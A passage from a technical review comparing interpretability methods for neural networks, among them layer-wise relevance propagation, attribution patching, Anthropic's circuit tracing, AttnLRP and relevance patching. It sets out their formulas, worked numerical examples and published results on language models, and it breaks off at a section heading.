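with the multiplication done entry by entry. The starting point is a layer in which no token attends to any other. Nanda's "attention attribution" is the same calculation with one gradient instead of 20. Even the next step matches, since both ranked heads by their largest score. Hao and colleagues also found that the attention weight itself can mislead. The token that separates two sentences received a lot of attention but had little effect on the prediction.

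When they kept only the two highest-scoring heads in each layer, the model still performed well, and removing just those heads made its accuracy collapse. They then added up the scores of all the heads in each layer and linked the strongest connections into a tree that runs from the input words to the prediction. The tree therefore shows which tokens exchanged information but not which head carried it.

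### Paths

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, came closest to describing a circuit. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to an input is a sum over all routes between them, and each route contributes the product of the derivatives along it:

influence of a path = average of (∂p₂/∂p₁) · (∂p₃/∂p₂) · … · (∂m/∂pₙ)

They averaged over a straight line starting at the embedding of BERT's placeholder for a missing word. At the level of attention heads, BERT has at least 100 billion paths for a sentence of about ten words, so they searched greedily. They first chose the most influential position in each layer. Between those positions, they then chose either one attention head or the skip connection, which carries the vector past the attention layer unchanged.

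Their main task was subject-verb agreement, which Marks and colleagues also used later. Their metric was a logit difference, such as "is" minus "are". To test the paths, they kept only the positions on them and set everything else to zero. On sentences with a distracting noun in a relative clause, the reduced model was right 96 per cent of the time, the same as the full model. When they also restricted which heads and skip connections it could use, accuracy fell to 70 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The paths therefore identified the important positions much better than the important heads.

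The goal and the test both resemble those of later circuit discovery, but the score differs from the one in edge attribution patching. It multiplies gradients together without multiplying by a difference in activation. It is also computed for one path at a time, whereas edge attribution patching scores every connection from the same few passes.

Berlin researchers scored paths as well, at first in graph neural networks. These take a graph as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule, and each layer updates every node using its neighbours. The paths, called walks, contain one node from each layer. Schnake and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, applied LRP repeatedly, each time keeping only the relevance that passed through the next node on the walk. Suppose the output is 10, and LRP assigns 6 of it to node A in the last layer,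 then passes two thirds of that to node C in the layer below. The walk from C through A then has a relevance of 4.

A network with L layers and M nodes has M^(L+1) possible walks, so listing them all soon becomes impractical. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2026) finds the most relevant walks without listing them all, and extends the approach to any feed-forward network. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) scores whole subgraphs. These subgraphs are parts of the input, such as groups of atoms, so scoring them is different from scoring a circuit, which is part of the model.

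Concept relevance propagation does go through the model's own parts. Achtibat and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, restricted LRP's backward pass to chosen channels in a hidden layer. This gives each channel its own heatmap, showing which pixels mattered to the prediction through that channel. In one photograph, a channel for fur mattered more to the prediction "dog" than a channel for eyes, which an ordinary heatmap did not reveal. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies the method to DNA, to find which letters of a sequence contribute to a prediction about a cell type through a given unit. In both cases, the paths pass through one intermediate component, and the result is still a map of the input.

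### The contrasting prompt

These works mostly used zero, a black image or an uninformative word as the reference, or had no explicit reference at all. None took its reference values from a contrasting prompt, so they lacked the control that the John and Mary pair provides. Vig and colleagues used contrasting prompts in 2020, but without gradients. Eckstein and colleagues combined a contrasting input with gradients in 2021, but only for images.

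The new part of attribution patching is therefore its combination of contrasting prompts with gradients for every component of a language model. Edge attribution patching adds connections between whole components. Both are smaller steps than applying attribution inside the network.

Most of the closest precedents came from NVIDIA, Google, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and from Microsoft researchers working with Beihang and Peking universities. This work was done outside Europe and the LRP school, so a comparison limited to Berlin and Anthropic would miss it. In the table, a dash means that the method lacks that ingredient.

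| Work | Internal units | Edges or paths | Contrasting reference | Comparison with patching or removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molchanov and colleagues, 2016 | channels | – | – | one channel at a time |
| Leino and colleagues, 2018 | neurons, channels | – | – | groups of units |
| *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, 2018 | neurons, channels, positions | between layers | – | – |
| Dhamdhere and colleagues, 2018 | filters | input through one unit | – | one filter at a time |
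| Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018 | neurons | – | – (black image) | groups of neurons |
| Michel and colleagues, 2019 | heads | – | – | one head at a time |
| Voita and colleagues, 2019 | heads | – | – | – |
| Yeom and colleagues, 2019 | filters, weights | single weights | – | groups of filters |
| Hao and colleagues, 2020 | attention weights | token to token | – | groups of heads |
| Vig and colleagues, 2020 | neurons, heads | – | yes | exact patching, no gradients |
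| Schnake and colleagues, 2020 | graph nodes in each layer | walks | – | – |
| Lu and colleagues, 2020 | positions, heads | paths | – | everything off the paths |
| Dai and colleagues, 2021 | MLP neurons | – | – | groups of neurons |
| Eckstein and colleagues, 2021 | feature maps | – | yes (image) | pixels only |
| Achtibat and colleagues, 2022 | channels | input through chosen channels | – | – |
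| Attribution patching, 2023 | all components | – | yes | one component at a time |
| Edge attribution patching, 2023 | all components | all connections | yes | one connection at a time |

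## Are linearized attribution graphs a form of relevance propagation?

An attribution graph maps a model's computation on one prompt. Its edges show how much each active unit contributed to later units and to the output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's method for building these graphs and applied it to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Unlike edge attribution patching, the method needs no contrasting prompt. It makes the model linear between one unit and the next, so the contributions to each unit add up exactly. LRP's rules for transformers linearize several of the same operations in the same way, and for a single connection the two calculations give the same number.

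### How circuit tracing builds a graph

The MLP layers are the main obstacle. Their neurons apply a nonlinear function, and Ameisen and colleagues consider neurons poor units of explanation because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. They therefore train a transcoder, a sparse network that imitates an MLP layer with more interpretable units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, called its pre-activation, and outputs that sum if it exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. Of up to 30 million units, about a hundred are active at each token. In Anthropic's "cross-layer" version, a unit reads from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

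The imitation is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs in an 18-layer research model with their largest transcoder for it, and the result predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts. To study a particular prompt, they therefore correct the replacement:

1. Run the original model on the prompt, and store its attention weights, its normalization denominators and the output of every MLP.
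2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoder, and add error terms that make up the difference between its outputs and the stored ones.
3. Freeze the attention weights and the normalization denominators at their stored values.
4. For each active unit, run a backward pass from its pre-activation to find how strongly each earlier unit affects it.
5. Multiply each of these effects by the earlier unit's activation.

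The corrected model reproduces all the original's logits on that prompt. The edge from a source unit s to a target unit t is

edge(s → t) = aₛ · w(s → t)

where aₛ is the activation of the source and w(s → t) is the derivative of the target's pre-activation with respect to aₛ, with all nonlinearities frozen. This derivative covers every route from s to t that passes through no other MLP, whether along the residual stream or through attention heads. Because every step on these routes is linear, the incoming edges add up to the target's pre-activation:

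hₜ = Σₛ aₛ · w(s → t)

The sum includes edges from the token embeddings and the error terms, which have no incoming edges. Suppose one source has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5, another has an activation of 4 and a weight of −0.25, and an error term contributes 0.5. The edges are 3, −1 and 0.5, and the target's pre-activation is 2.5.

In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model completes an invented acronym by continuing "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each runs through units that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then to a unit that promotes "DAG" as a whole.

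### Earlier transcoder graphs

Ameisen and colleagues credit the core logic of their graphs to Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues, who had published transcoder graphs in 2024. They also name *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) as a close predecessor. Both groups computed graphs for single prompts and held the attention weights constant. Anthropic added cross-layer units, separate nodes for the error terms, a different pruning method and better tools for displaying the graphs.

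Ge and colleagues, at Fudan University, worked on GPT-2 small. They scored a unit v's contribution to a later quantity t by

score of v = aᵥ · ∂aₜ/∂aᵥ

which is gradient × input applied to learned features. They proved that the scores of the graph's starting points, such as the token embeddings, add up to the activation of t. This is the conservation property under another description. The units in their graph are ReLUs, and with constant attention weights everything between the units is linear, so LRP's 0-rule would give the same scores. Ge and colleagues' theorem leaves out biases, although their transcoders have them, and a bias would take a share of the total just as it does in LRP.

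Individual scores can exceed the total even when conservation holds. Ge and colleagues studied a feature that is active inside square brackets. At three tokens in a test string, one earlier feature for the opening bracket accounted for 104, 103 and 314 per cent of its activation. Negative contributions, mostly from a feature for the closing bracket, cancelled the excess.

Ge and colleagues also use the backward pass to prune the graph. They stop the gradient at a low-scoring unit as soon as they reach it, so no credit passes from later units to earlier ones through a unit that the final graph leaves out. Most earlier methods finish the backward pass before discarding low-scoring units. On 20 John and Mary prompts, graphs pruned during the backward pass accounted for more of the logit than graphs of the same size pruned afterwards.

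### LRP's rules for transformers

LRP needed new rules for transformers because attention heads multiply activations together and normalization divides by a quantity that depends on the whole input. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) found that gradient × input loses conservation in both operations. Its solution treats the attention weights and the normalization denominator as constants, then applies ordinary gradient × input. Circuit tracing freezes the same two quantities.

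The loss at a normalization layer is almost total. Ali and colleagues proved that the scores below the layer add up to only

ε / (ε + variance of the input)

of the scores above it, where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With a typical ε of 0.000001 and a variance of 1, about a millionth of the total remains. The reason is the same one that made attribution patching inaccurate at normalization: the gradient in the input's own direction is nearly zero. Relevance can bypass most normalization layers along the residual stream, but not the last one, which stands directly before the logits. Without freezing, the gradient × input scores of everything written to the final residual stream therefore add up to almost nothing, however large the logit.

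Ali and colleagues used the ordinary gradient for the MLPs' activation functions. Later implementations use the identity rule, which passes all the relevance of a function's output to its single input. This rule replaces the function's slope with the ratio of its output to its input, the same substitution that Ancona and colleagues had found. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) proved in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that freezing a few quantities in the forward pass and then applying gradient × input implements this rule and the other transformer rules.

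Multiplication needs a decision about how to divide the credit. If two activations of 3 and 4 give a product of 12, gradient × input assigns 12 to each, for a total of 24. There are two common ways to restore conservation:

- Freeze one factor and assign all 12 to the other. Ali and colleagues' rule for attention does this, with the attention weight as the frozen factor.
- Assign half to each factor, 6 and 6. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues use this "half-rule" for the gates in newer models' MLPs, which multiply two sets of activations together.

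The constant-attention version of LRP is still used. *HiLRP* (2026), a method for image transformers, freezes both the attention weights and the normalization denominators. Its algorithm stops with an error if the user has left a normalization layer unmodified.

### AttnLRP and the choice of where to attend

Treating attention weights as constant gives no credit to the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, developed rules that do. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes them in three steps. First, the half-rule divides the relevance of a head's output between the attention weights and the values, which are the vectors that the head copies. Next, a new rule carries the weights' share back through the softmax to the attention scores. Finally, the half-rule divides that share between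 the queries and keys.

The rule for the softmax is gradient × input, which does not conserve total relevance across the inputs. Achtibat and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a softmax produces non-zero weights even when all its inputs are zero. They treat that output as a hidden bias, which absorbs part of the relevance.

Suppose a head has attention scores of 2 and 0 for two tokens, which give weights of 0.88 and 0.12, and the tokens' values are 5 and 0. The output is 4.40. If attention is held constant, the first token's value receives all 4.40. Under AttnLRP, the value and the weight each receive 2.20. Of the weight's share, 0.52 reaches the attention score and 1.68 is absorbed by the hidden bias.

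The bias absorbs more relevance as the head's attention concentrates on one position. If the scores are 10 and 0, the output is almost exactly 5, but only about 0.001 of relevance reaches the attention score. This is the saturation problem that AtP\* fixed for attribution patching. Elhage and colleagues had warned in 2021 that gradient-based attribution would give too little credit to whatever makes a head attend almost entirely to one position. So AttnLRP can in principle assign relevance to the attention scores, but it assigns them very little when one score is much higher than the rest.

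Experiments do not settle which version is better. Achtibat and colleagues removed input tokens in order of their scores and measured how quickly Llama 2's predictions on Wikipedia text changed. AttnLRP scored 10.9, constant attention 7.9 and gradient × input 0.2. On a question-answering task with Mixtral, the top-scoring token was part of the answer 96 per cent of the time with AttnLRP and 50 per cent with constant attention. With Flan-T5, which has only standard attention, the figures were 94 and 91 per cent. Much of the difference in Mixtral may therefore come from its additional softmax and gating layers, which route tokens between sub-networks.

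Arras and colleagues, from the same Berlin institute, tested the methods on about 29,000 sentences in which a model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb. They checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, constant attention | 74% | 82% | 69% | 75% |
| AttnLRP | 71% | 78% | 88% | 89% |
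| Gradient × input | 26% | 32% | 37% | 38% |
| Random scores | 28% | 28% | 24% | 24% |

The version that holds attention constant does slightly better in GPT-2 and clearly worse in Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why. Both versions do far better than plain gradient × input, which does no better than chance in GPT-2 small. The test measures whether a method highlights the right word, not whether it correctly divides credit between a head's values and its attention pattern.

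### Matching the two methods operation by operation

The table compares circuit tracing with the two main versions of LRP for language models. The middle column includes the rules that later implementations added to Ali and colleagues' version.

| Operation | Circuit tracing | LRP, constant attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layers, residual stream | ordinary derivative | 0-rule or ε-rule | ε-rule |
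| Normalization | denominator frozen | denominator frozen | denominator frozen |
| Attention weight × value | weight frozen | weight frozen | half to each |
| Softmax, queries and keys | no credit | no credit | gradient × input, then half to each |
| MLP activation function | transcoder replaces the MLP | identity rule | identity rule |
| Gate inside the MLP | transcoder replaces the MLP | half to each | half to each |
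| Result | an edge for each pair of active units | a score for each unit and input | a score for each unit and input |

For linear layers, the ordinary derivative and the 0-rule lead to the same scores, so the first three rows match exactly between circuit tracing and constant-attention LRP. The agreement extends to the formula for an edge. In LRP, a target unit with relevance Rₜ passes to a source unit

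(aₛ · w(s → t) / hₜ) · Rₜ

If we use LRP's 0-rule to explain the target unit's pre-activation instead of the model's output, then Rₜ = hₜ and the relevance assigned to the source reduces to aₛ · w(s → t), which equals the edge in circuit tracing.

The agreement also holds over several steps. In the earlier example, the target had incoming edges of 3, −1 and 0.5 and a pre-activation of 2.5. If the target feeds a logit with a weight of 2, it contributes 5, which the 0-rule divides among the three sources as 6, −2 and 1. Multiplying the source activations by the weights along each path gives the same scores, because an active transcoder unit outputs its pre-activation unchanged. Running LRP on the corrected replacement model is therefore the same as following the edges of its attribution graph.

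The way Ameisen and colleagues prune their graphs is even more like LRP. A full graph can have millions of edges, so they keep the units that most affect the output, directly or through other units. To find these, they divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges entering the same target. Influence then flows back from the logits in these proportions. In the example, the three sources receive 67, 22 and 11 per cent of the target's influence. Every unit passes on all the influence it receives, so the procedure conserves the total, as LRP does. Unlike LRP, it ignores signs, so a source that opposes the output can rank as highly as one that supports it. With the default settings, pruning removes about nine tenths of the units and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

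### What freezing the denominator gets right and wrong

Normalization is the clearest case of both traditions overriding the true gradient, and a small example shows what they gain and lose. Let the metric be the first entry of a vector after division by the vector's length:

f(x) = x₁ / ‖x‖

For x = (3, 4), the length is 5 and f = 0.6. The gradient is (0.128, −0.096). The second component is negative because increasing x₂ makes the vector longer and so reduces f. Gradient × input gives

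3 · 0.128 + 4 · (−0.096) = 0.384 − 0.384 = 0

The scores sum to zero, although the metric is 0.6. If the denominator is held constant at 5, the gradient is (0.2, 0) and the scores are 0.6 and 0, which sum to the metric.

The two gradients also give different predictions for a change in the input:

| New value of x | True change in f | Estimate with frozen denominator | Estimate with true gradient |
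|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, 4) | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.768 |
| (0, 4) | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.384 |
| (3.1, 4) | +0.0126 | +0.0200 | +0.0128 |
| (6, 8) | 0 | +0.6 | 0 |

Freezing is exact whenever the length stays the same, as in the first row. It is also exact when x₁ drops to zero, because the length then no longer matters. For very small changes, the true gradient is more accurate by definition. It also correctly predicts no change when the whole vector doubles, whereas the frozen version wrongly predicts one.

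Whether to freeze the normalization denominators depends on the question. Kramár and colleagues observed that residual streams from two prompts usually have similar norms, which favours freezing when estimating the effect of copying activations from one prompt to another. Freezing is less suitable for predicting what happens when a researcher strongly amplifies one feature. Ameisen and colleagues found that their corrected replacement model often got the size of such effects wrong several layers later, even when it got the direction roughly right. They suspect this is because the frozen denominators don't respond to the change.

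Achtibat and colleagues present the frozen denominator as a result of deep Taylor decomposition. They expand the normalization layer around an input of zero, because expanding around the actual input would lose nearly all the relevance. At zero, each output depends only on the corresponding input, which therefore receives all the relevance. But the slope there is 1/√ε, or 1,000 for the typical value of ε, so the expansion is a very poor approximation of the layer on real inputs. Sixt and Landgraf's objection that one can choose the expansion point to get the rule one wants applies here. The conservation argument and the table above are better reasons to freeze the denominator.

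### What circuit tracing does differently

LRP and circuit tracing differ most in how they treat MLPs. LRP passes relevance through the original neurons and needs no training. Circuit tracing trains a cross-layer transcoder to replace the neurons with units that people can more easily label, such as one that promotes "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder with 5 million units for a model with 9 billion parameters would take about 3,800 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

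Because the neurons have been replaced, the graph also describes a substitute model, which may reach the same output in a different way. The error terms mark what the transcoder failed to capture, and they can dominate the graph. In one case, Haiku refused a malware request whose spelling the user had scrambled. Almost all the active nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the refusal. LRP has no such gaps, but it assigns its scores to neurons whose meaning may be unclear.

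Ge and colleagues point out another advantage of transcoders. When two transcoder units are connected directly through the residual stream, the weight between them is the same for every prompt, and only the activations change. With the identity rule, however, the frozen ratio of output to input changes with each prompt. We can therefore learn something general about the replacement model from a connection between two transcoder units, although connections through attention heads still depend on the prompt.

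Circuit tracing also keeps the individual connections between units, while LRP normally sums the relevance that flows through them. LRP computes each unit's total relevance over all routes to the output in one backward pass through the model. Circuit tracing needs a backward pass for every target unit, so the compute it needs grows with the number of active units. This difference reflects what researchers chose to compute, since LRP's rules can start and stop anywhere in the model. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* had defined LRP between any two neurons in 2019.

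Achtibat and colleagues used LRP on internal units of a language model a year before *Circuit Tracing*. They asked Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, where ice bears live, and used AttnLRP to find a neuron in layer 17 that was important for the answer "Arctic". The neuron was most active on texts about cold weather. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model answered that ice bears live in a candy store. They did not draw a graph of how the units were connected.

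### The missing influence on attention

Circuit tracing shows what information a head moved from one token to another, but not why the head attended to that token. Constant-attention LRP has the same gap. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many cases this gap makes their circuit-tracing graphs "essentially useless".

In one example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but omits the important step, in which an attention head located the word that had followed "Aunt" before. Multiple-choice questions cause a similar problem. When the model correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to the letter B in the prompt but omitted how the model identified 1945 as correct.

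Ge and colleagues had a partial solution. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, each of which is a sum of contributions from earlier features, so the score is exactly a sum over pairs of features, one from each token. In a sentence that mentions "WebM" and later repeats "Web", GPT-2 small predicts "M". Ge and colleagues traced the relevant head's attention to a pair of features, one for "Web" at the current token and one at the earlier "M" that indicated the previous token was "Web".

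Scores for pairs of features explain more than AttnLRP's scores for single units, because neither feature in a pair would attract the head's attention without the other. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and the interesting behaviour may be spread over several heads. Ameisen and colleagues considered this one of the most important problems for future work.

### Who froze attention first?

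Circuit tracing's frozen attention comes from earlier work at Anthropic. In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the "Freezing Attention Patterns Trick". They imagined running a model once to record its attention weights, then again with those weights fixed. In the simplified models they studied, which had no MLPs or normalization, this makes the logits a linear function of the input tokens. They also noted that normalization is linear apart from a variable scaling factor. Ameisen and colleagues cite this work as the source of frozen attention, and say that it also sketched the extension to MLPs that they use.

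Ali and colleagues published their LRP rules for transformers in February 2022, two months after the paper by Elhage and colleagues, so the Anthropic version cannot derive from those rules. But LRP had treated gates as constants long before. Arras and colleagues trace the rule to their group's 2017 work on recurrent networks, an older type of language model in which one activation controls how much of another passes through. An attention weight acts as a gate in the same sense, and Ali and colleagues say they were following a 2019 paper on recurrent networks.

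Anthropic's researchers could have known the 2017 rule, so the dates alone do not prove that they arrived at frozen attention independently, but their different aim makes it plausible. Elhage and colleagues wanted to expand a transformer into separate paths whose weights they could read, while the Berlin researchers wanted scores that add up to the output. Both groups needed to make a product linear, and the simplest way to do that is to hold one factor constant. Frozen attention was therefore probably a reinvention of an LRP rule. Transcoder graphs are an extension, because no one in either tradition had previously combined frozen attention with trained replacements for the MLPs.

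The two lines of work had also begun to overlap before *Circuit Tracing*. In 2023, Javier Ferrando and colleagues introduced ALTI-Logit, which divides a logit among input tokens and MLP outputs. According to Arras and colleagues, it follows Elhage and colleagues' description of the residual stream and freezes attention and normalization, as Ali and colleagues did. It does not trace credit back through the MLPs, so it avoids the nonlinearity that transcoders were meant to replace.

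### Attribution graphs built from LRP

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built attribution graphs directly from AttnLRP, with no transcoder, to find out why language models fail on standard benchmarks. They considered transcoder graphs impractical for this because each model needs its own transcoder and the method usually works only on short prompts. Their failure cases on GAIA2, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, averaged more than 12,000 tokens.

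The metric is the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of a better alternative. Each node in the graph is the whole residual stream at one token and layer, and each edge is the relevance that AttnLRP passes from a node to one in the layer below. A single backward pass gives the relevance of every node but not of the edges, which would need a separate pass for each node. Tan and colleagues made this more efficient by processing many nodes in one batch, a technique they took from software for transcoder graphs, so their method draws openly on both relevance propagation and mechanistic interpretability.

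Because AttnLRP assigns relevance to queries and keys, these graphs include some of the influence on attention that circuit tracing leaves out. They are also much coarser. A node that stands for an entire residual stream shows where information was, but not which of the many features there mattered. Tan and colleagues suggest, as future work, refining the important parts of a graph down to single neurons.

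They selected only failures in which the wrong token was the first point where the model went wrong, and replacing it with the alternative put the model back on a correct path. Only 17 to 41 per cent of the failures on each of four benchmarks met these conditions, which left about 200 cases, all from models with at most 4 billion parameters. The attributions were informative for some of these cases but not others. The strict selection probably favoured the method, since many failures have no single wrong token to explain.

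## What happened when relevance propagation was put into circuit discovery?

In 2025, two groups replaced the gradient in attribution patching with LRP's backward pass. Rezaei Jafari's group, which includes Nanda and two researchers at TU Berlin, named the method relevance patching (RelP). On the John and Mary task, RelP agrees with activation patching far better than attribution patching does. In other tests, its advantage is smaller or absent.

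### What RelP changes

RelP keeps the difference between the two runs and multiplies it by a different number:

score of a = (a_source − a_base) · ρ

Here ρ is the propagation coefficient, computed by a backward pass through the base run under LRP's rules. RelP needs the same three passes as attribution patching.

For GPT-2 and Pythia, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues changed the backward pass only by freezing the normalization denominators and using LRP's identity rule at each activation function, which replaces the slope with the ratio of output to input. For Qwen2 and Gemma 2, whose MLPs contain gates, they also halved the gradient through each gate. They left the gradient through attention unchanged, although LRP has rules for it. Nanda had already proposed freezing normalization in his original post, so the identity rule was the only new change for GPT-2 and Pythia.

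A single unit shows when the identity rule helps. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z, so RelP's identity rule uses Φ(z) as the slope.

| Change in z, base to source | True change in output | Estimate from the gradient | Estimate from the identity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | −1.95 | −2.17 | −1.95 |
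| 2 to −1 | −2.11 | −3.26 | −2.93 |
| −1 to 2 | +2.11 | −0.25 | +0.48 |
| 2 to 2.1 | +0.108 | +0.109 | +0.098 |

The identity rule is exact when the source value is zero, and it is more accurate than the gradient for the other two large changes. In the third row, the gradient has the wrong sign because GELU slopes slightly downwards at −1. The identity rule gets the sign right but gives less than a quarter of the effect. For the small change in the last row, the gradient is more accurate, as it must be for small enough changes.

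The third row also shows that RelP lacks LRP's conservation property. LRP's scores add up to the metric because it measures each activation from zero. RelP measures activations from their values on another prompt, so its scores need not add up to the difference in the metric between the two runs. The support for RelP therefore comes from experiments rather than from the theory behind LRP.

### How closely RelP matches patching

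Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of prompts for the John and Mary task from three sentence templates. For eight models, they computed the exact effect of patching the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and then measured how well each method's estimates correlated with these effects. Each cell gives the correlation, rounded to two decimal places, for attribution patching first and for RelP second:

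| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.67 / 0.88 | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.55 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 / 0.90 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 / 0.92 | 0.93 / 0.97 | 0.72 / 0.98 |
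| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |

RelP came closer to activation patching than attribution patching did in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 small, where attribution patching was already very accurate. In five other models, the gain for attention outputs was no more than 0.04. These small gains are unsurprising, since RelP left the gradient inside attention unchanged.

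The largest difference is for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, where the unrounded correlations are 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. A single bad estimate can reduce a correlation to zero. Suppose five layers have true effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a method estimates 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0. The correlation is exactly zero, although four of the five estimates are perfect. Something similar may have happened here. Nanda had found that attribution patching fails on the first MLP of GPT-2 small, and the plots by Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show RelP correcting this layer in both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large. The correction is still important because a researcher relying on the uncorrected estimates could miss a layer with a large effect.

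The experiment does not show which of the two changes produced the gains. Attribution patching with frozen normalization, Nanda's own remedy, would have been the natural comparison, but the results include only the unmodified version of attribution patching, not this one or AtP\*.

RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62 on Qwen2-7B, by far the largest of the eight models, compared with 0.92 to 0.98 on the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B with the same rules. One model is too little evidence for a trend, but it is a reason not to assume that results from GPT-2 apply to larger models. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also acknowledge that somebody has to choose suitable rules for each architecture, which ordinary gradients do not require.

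### From features back to neurons

Agreement with patching is useful mainly if it leads to better circuits, so Rezaei Jafari and colleagues repeated Marks and colleagues' experiment, which used integrated gradients to find circuits of learned features for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. They used the same sparse autoencoders, chose the circuits using 300 prompts, and tested them on 100 others. RelP's feature circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and RelP needed only one backward pass. Its neuron circuits were more faithful than those from integrated gradients, as were its feature circuits after the researchers removed the error terms for the attention and MLP layers.

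The second group, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), worked at Stanford and Transluce, a lab that studies AI systems. They say in a footnote to *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that they developed the method concurrently and adopted the name RelP for simplicity. They cite the LRP papers for their rules, so both groups borrowed from LRP openly. They used the method to challenge the common belief that circuits made of neurons are too large to be useful and that researchers must train autoencoders or transcoders to get small ones.

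Arora and colleagues first changed which values they counted as neurons. The last step of an MLP layer uses a matrix called the down-projection to mix the neurons' activations. They say earlier comparisons with learned features had treated the entries of the mixed output as the neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, one active neuron can write to all 4,096 entries of that output, so a circuit may need thousands of entries to capture what a single neuron did. When they scored the neurons before the down-projection instead, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They used integrated gradients for both versions, so this reduction did not come from RelP.

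After this change, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features. Switching from integrated gradients to RelP closed the remaining gap. On four kinds of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the behaviour, and removing them destroyed nearly all of it. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons at each token position. The evaluation replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations and used the unmodified model, so RelP's altered backward pass could not influence the result.

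In Arora and colleagues' experiments, RelP clearly helped in scoring neurons, MLP outputs and the residual stream. It helped only slightly with autoencoder features of the MLP outputs, and not at all with those of the residual stream.

Most of these experiments used pairs of prompts, one with a singular subject and one with a plural subject. Arora and colleagues also tried single prompts, with zero as the reference. RelP then becomes ordinary LRP, since each score is an activation times its propagation coefficient. RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients, but the single prompts came from the same templates, and the metric still compared the singular and plural forms of the verb. This setup is only slightly closer to ordinary text, where it may be unclear which two answers to compare.

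### Connections between neurons

Arora and colleagues also scored the connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons. Write c for the amount that source neuron s contributes to target neuron t, computed with the same frozen quantities. They weight the connection by

flow(s → t) = (c / activation of t) · score of t

This has the same form as LRP's 0-rule. Blocking the gradient at the MLP layers between two neurons gave the best results, because each connection then reflected only the direct effect of one neuron on the other. About 100,000 connections were enough for a faithfulness above 80 per cent, better than integrated gradients achieved.

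To see whether such circuits are interpretable, the researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Anthropic had used transcoders to study the same kind of question in a different model. RelP gave high scores to 257 neurons, and they picked 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed most meaningful. These fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's, including one for Texas and one that promotes the name of a capital.

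The match is weak evidence by itself, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and already knew Anthropic's groups. Their interventions are better evidence. Changing the strength of any group except "state" changed the model's answer, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. On most of their 50 questions about capitals, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital. But Arora and colleagues found that a reasonably complete circuit contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

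In their versions of RelP, Arora and colleagues froze the attention weights, as circuit tracing does, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not. Freezing the weights leaves out components that act only by changing where a later head attends, including some heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the John and Mary task. Results for one version therefore may not hold for the other.

### Where the advantage disappears

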